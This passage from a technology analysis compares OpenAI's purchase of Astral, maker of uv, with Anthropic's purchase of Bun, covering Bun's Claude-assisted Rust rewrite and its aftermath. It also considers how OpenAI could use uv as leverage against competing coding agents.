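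One of the July talks suggests that python.org would struggle to find people for the work. Ned Deily, who maintains the macOS installers, asked whether Python should still provide them. He had sometimes been their only maintainer for "too long", and could only guess who used them. Larson reports that Homebrew, Conda, uv and Apple all build their own Python for macOS. Deily hopes to automate the official builds, as Python's developers have already done for Windows. Relocatable builds for Linux would need the same automation and someone to repair it.

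Until official builds exist, a company that doesn't want to use Astral's builds can get Python from its Linux distribution or Conda. It could also run Astral's scripts itself and install the resulting builds with jmpnop's fork of uv, but it would then be responsible for every security update.

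## Bun under Anthropic and the rivalry between coding agents

Before OpenAI bought Astral, its main rival in coding agents, Anthropic, announced on 2 December 2025 that it was buying Bun, a tool that many programmers depended on. Bun does for JavaScript much of what uv does for Python. Its first year under Anthropic is the closest comparison for what may happen to uv.

### What Bun does for Claude Code

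JavaScript is the programming language that web browsers run. To run it anywhere else, such as on a server, a programmer needs a separate program called a runtime. Node.js is the usual choice. Bun is a faster alternative that can also install packages, run tests and combine a project's files into a few. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021.

Bun can also pack a JavaScript program and Bun itself into one file that runs on computers without Bun or Node.js. *Anthropic acquires Bun* (Willison, 2025) reports that Anthropic adopted Bun for its coding agent, Claude Code, in July 2025. Millions of people now run Claude Code with Bun inside it, and Sumner wrote in Bun's announcement of the sale that "if Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." A serious fault in Bun could, for example, stop the agent from starting.

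Bun had raised $26 million from investors and had no revenue, though Sumner said the money would have lasted more than four years. He had talked to several of Anthropic's competitors before deciding that Anthropic would win.

Sumner promised that Bun would stay open source under the MIT licence, that the same team would keep working on it in public, and that it would be "extremely actively maintained". He also expected new versions to come out faster. Anthropic repeated the licence promise in its own post. OpenAI and Astral made no such promise in March.

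### The rewrite in Rust

The biggest change came in May 2026, when Sumner had Claude translate Bun from Zig, a less common programming language, into Rust. He added a guide for the translation to Bun's public code on 4 May. Programmers objected, and he replied the next day that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". On 14 May he merged the translation into the main version. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, a critique that sets out this timeline, accepts that people may change their minds about an experiment but argues that Bun has lost most of its users' trust.

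Sumner's reason was that Bun kept having memory errors. For example, Bun might set aside some memory for a download and release it when the user cancels. If another part of Bun then writes the next piece of the download there, it may overwrite something else or crash. Programmers have to prevent this themselves in Zig, whereas Rust's compiler rejects most such code before it can run.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days. One copy translated a file, and two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. Nobody read all of the million or so new lines. Sumner relied on Bun's tests, which all had to pass on every supported system before he merged the code.

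The tests missed at least 19 new faults, all since fixed. In one case, a line of Zig both added a file to a list and checked the result. The closest equivalent in Rust runs only in developers' test builds, so users' copies did not add the file, and web pages under development sometimes failed to update.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), asked why anyone should trust these tests to check a million unreviewed lines when they had missed so many bugs in the old code. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors that the tests missed, but about 4% of the new code is in sections where the programmer switches off some of the compiler's checks. Kelley also argued that Bun's developers could have made some of the improvements in Zig, though he admitted he had not expected the translation to work at all.

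Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, in a newsletter for software engineers, was more favourable. It presented the rewrite as a model for other projects with thorough tests, an engineer who knows the code very well and a large budget. At Anthropic's public prices, Claude's work before the merge would have cost about $165,000. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) noted that work had continued since and guessed that the total was approaching $800,000.

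The purchase almost certainly made the rewrite possible. Sumner used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. He wrote that the realistic alternative to the rewrite was to keep fixing the same kinds of bugs forever. Zig's developers also refuse contributions written with AI, and Bun's team had been maintaining its own fork of Zig, as Willison noted in April.

### Releases and complaints

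Bun's first stable Rust version came out on 20 August, 100 days after its last Zig version, 1.3.14, on 12 May. According to Lockwood, Bun had not gone a calendar month without a release since 2022. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists the dates that Sumner and Bun's account announced and then missed, starting with 7 July. Piirainen, who had moved all his development to Bun, complained shortly before the release that Bun's promises no longer meant anything.

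Version 1.4 was a large improvement by the developers' own measurements. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues and a startup time on Linux of 5.1 milliseconds, down from 10.9. Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. A server built with Fastify, a popular web toolkit, needed 120 megabytes of memory under heavy load, down from 233.

Bun had reached version 1.4.5 by 26 November, according to The Stack Sentinel's *Bun vs Node.js benchmark* (2026). It had put out a release about every 20 days since August, much less often than uv. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced on 10 October that the release added `bun check`, a built-in type checker. Astral announced `uv check` three days later, so both teams seem to think that a tool for running projects should also check types.

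Companies and volunteers have reacted differently to the new Bun. Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, used to include Node.js alongside Bun. In *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, Allam (2026) announced a new option that runs everything on Bun 1.4.4, without Node.js. The volunteers who maintain yt-dlp, a program for downloading online videos, list Bun as deprecated and support no version after 1.3.14, the last one written in Zig. devtake reports that they objected publicly to how Bun's team now develops the runtime.

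### Who writes Bun now

In June the analyst firm RedMonk checked Sumner's promises. RedMonk's *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic* (2026) found that Bun still had its MIT licence and that its developers were actively maintaining it in public. The promise about the team had not held. Of about seven identifiable employees from before the sale, at least four had left or stopped contributing. Another active contributor had made 745 commits before the sale and one after it.

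The number of contributors to Bun had roughly halved, and commits from outsiders had fallen sharply, though outsiders had never written much of the code. RedMonk thinks people are less willing to volunteer for a rich AI company than for a small startup. Outsiders may also see little point in competing with the project's bots.

Bots made more than half of Bun's commits in August 2025, four months before the sale, and their share has since peaked above 80%. In the month before version 1.4, by Piirainen's count, Bun's main bot made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. The bot also proposes changes faster than the team can handle them. It had 1,277 proposals waiting on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open proposals from all contributors.

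Bun also stopped donating to the foundation behind Zig, the project it had been built on. It gave $60,000 a year before the sale, and Kelley says the payments ended without a word. Astral's sponsorship of other maintainers, by contrast, reportedly grew after it joined OpenAI.

Bun's experience suggests that uv users should watch more than the licence. Anthropic kept its clearest promises, yet within six months of the sale Bun had a different team and was written in a different programming language. Astral's releases have been much steadier, but nobody appears to have published a similar count of who has written uv since March.

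### How Codex's position differs

Anthropic had to keep Bun working because Claude Code ran on it. The terminal version of Codex can start and edit code without uv. A broken uv release would disrupt Codex only on Python projects that use uv, and it would disrupt Claude Code on those projects too. OpenAI's use of Astral's tools for its own code partly offsets this weaker dependence.

Dependence also has drawbacks for other users. Even before the sale, Bun's team prioritized problems reported by the Claude Code team. Soon after the sale, it added Bun.Terminal, which lets a program control a text terminal. The critic of the rewrite thought ordinary websites would never need this and that the team had built it for Claude Code. Anyone can use it, including the makers of competing agents, but the developers could have spent the time on something else. OpenAI has less reason to tailor uv to Codex's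 needs.

Leaving Bun may also be easier than leaving uv. Bun closely imitates Node.js, so a program that avoids Bun-specific features can often move back to Node.js with few changes. A team leaving uv might need several tools to replace it.

### How OpenAI could use uv as leverage

When OpenAI announced the purchase, Willison wrote that one bad outcome would be OpenAI using uv as leverage against Anthropic. Claude Code needs uv to work on projects that rely on the tool, so OpenAI now controls software that its competitor's customers use every day.

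OpenAI could, for example, add features that work only with Codex. When an installation failed, uv might tell Codex exactly how to fix it and give every other program the usual error message. Codex would then fix the project on the first try, while Claude Code might need several. But uv's code is public, so Anthropic could find the check for Codex and remove it from its own copy. A feature that relied on an OpenAI server would be harder to copy. If OpenAI built missing wheels in advance for Codex users, as Astral once did for pyx customers, a fork would have no access to them.

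Codex could also get new versions of Astral's tools first. Something similar has happened with Bun. Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June, nine weeks before the stable release. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) reports finding Bun 1.4.0 in his copy of Claude Code on 19 July, when the newest stable version was still 1.3.14. He then learned that anyone could install a public test build, so competitors could have used the new code too, but they would have been relying on an unfinished version without having Bun's developers as colleagues.

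OpenAI could also collect usage data through uv. If it knew which packages people installed and which commands failed, it could learn where competing agents struggle and train Codex to do better. Users could see the data collection in the code, and many companies would probably block it or stop upgrading.

The subtlest method would be for Astral to fix bugs that affect Codex before those that affect Claude Code. Outsiders would find it hard to prove this, because every team has to put some bugs first. Maintaining a fork would also be a lot of work just to avoid a few weeks' delay.

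### What restrains OpenAI

Anthropic could fork uv in response to serious mistreatment by OpenAI, and could easily afford the developers. Since Bun's rewrite in Rust, Anthropic also employs people who maintain a package manager in that language, experience that most others who might fork uv lack.

OpenAI would also lose if Claude Code's users moved to a fork, because Python projects would be split between two versions of uv and Codex would have to handle both. Programmers who use neither agent might leave too, since they would have reason to expect similar treatment later.

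Anthropic has the same kind of power over competitors that build on Bun. OpenCode, another coding agent, was built on it when Anthropic bought Bun, and Sumner still named OpenCode as a user in July. This is mildly reassuring about uv, because OpenCode stayed even though Anthropic had seven months to make Bun unattractive to a competitor.

The evidence up to December 2026 also suggests that OpenAI has not used uv as leverage, though it has owned Astral for only about seven months. None of the main changes that Nesbitt lists for version 0.13.0 favours a particular coding agent.

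A feature for one agent would not prove bad intentions, either. The package manager pnpm can now put instructions for agents into folders such as the one Claude Code reads. If Astral added the same feature for Codex, it would be an ordinary convenience, unless Astral refused to support other agents.

### OpenAI's other developer tools

OpenAI has bought other companies that make tools for programmers, all of them recently. Shortly before the Astral announcement, it acquired Promptfoo, which makes an open-source tool for testing AI applications. Developers also use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors', so OpenAI has a more obvious conflict of interest with Promptfoo than with uv.

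Ona runs cloud computers on which coding agents can work without tying up someone's laptop. In *Ona is joining OpenAI*, Landgraf announced on 11 June that Ona's staff would join the Codex team, and told customers that Ona's work for them would "compound with OpenAI's ambition". That phrase gives little indication of how long customers can keep the existing service. The deal closed on 10 August. By then Ona's website was labelled "Part of OpenAI", but it still had links for signing in and contacting the sales team.

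Pierre, whose purchase OpenAI announced on 4 November, is more like Bun, because the Codex app already depended on its code. Pierre's Trees library displays a project's folders, and its Diffs library shows which lines of a file have changed. OpenAI plans to keep both open source and to build the features of Pierre's paid code storage service into Codex, according to *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI will then have less reason to run the storage service separately, though customers can keep using it after the deal closes.
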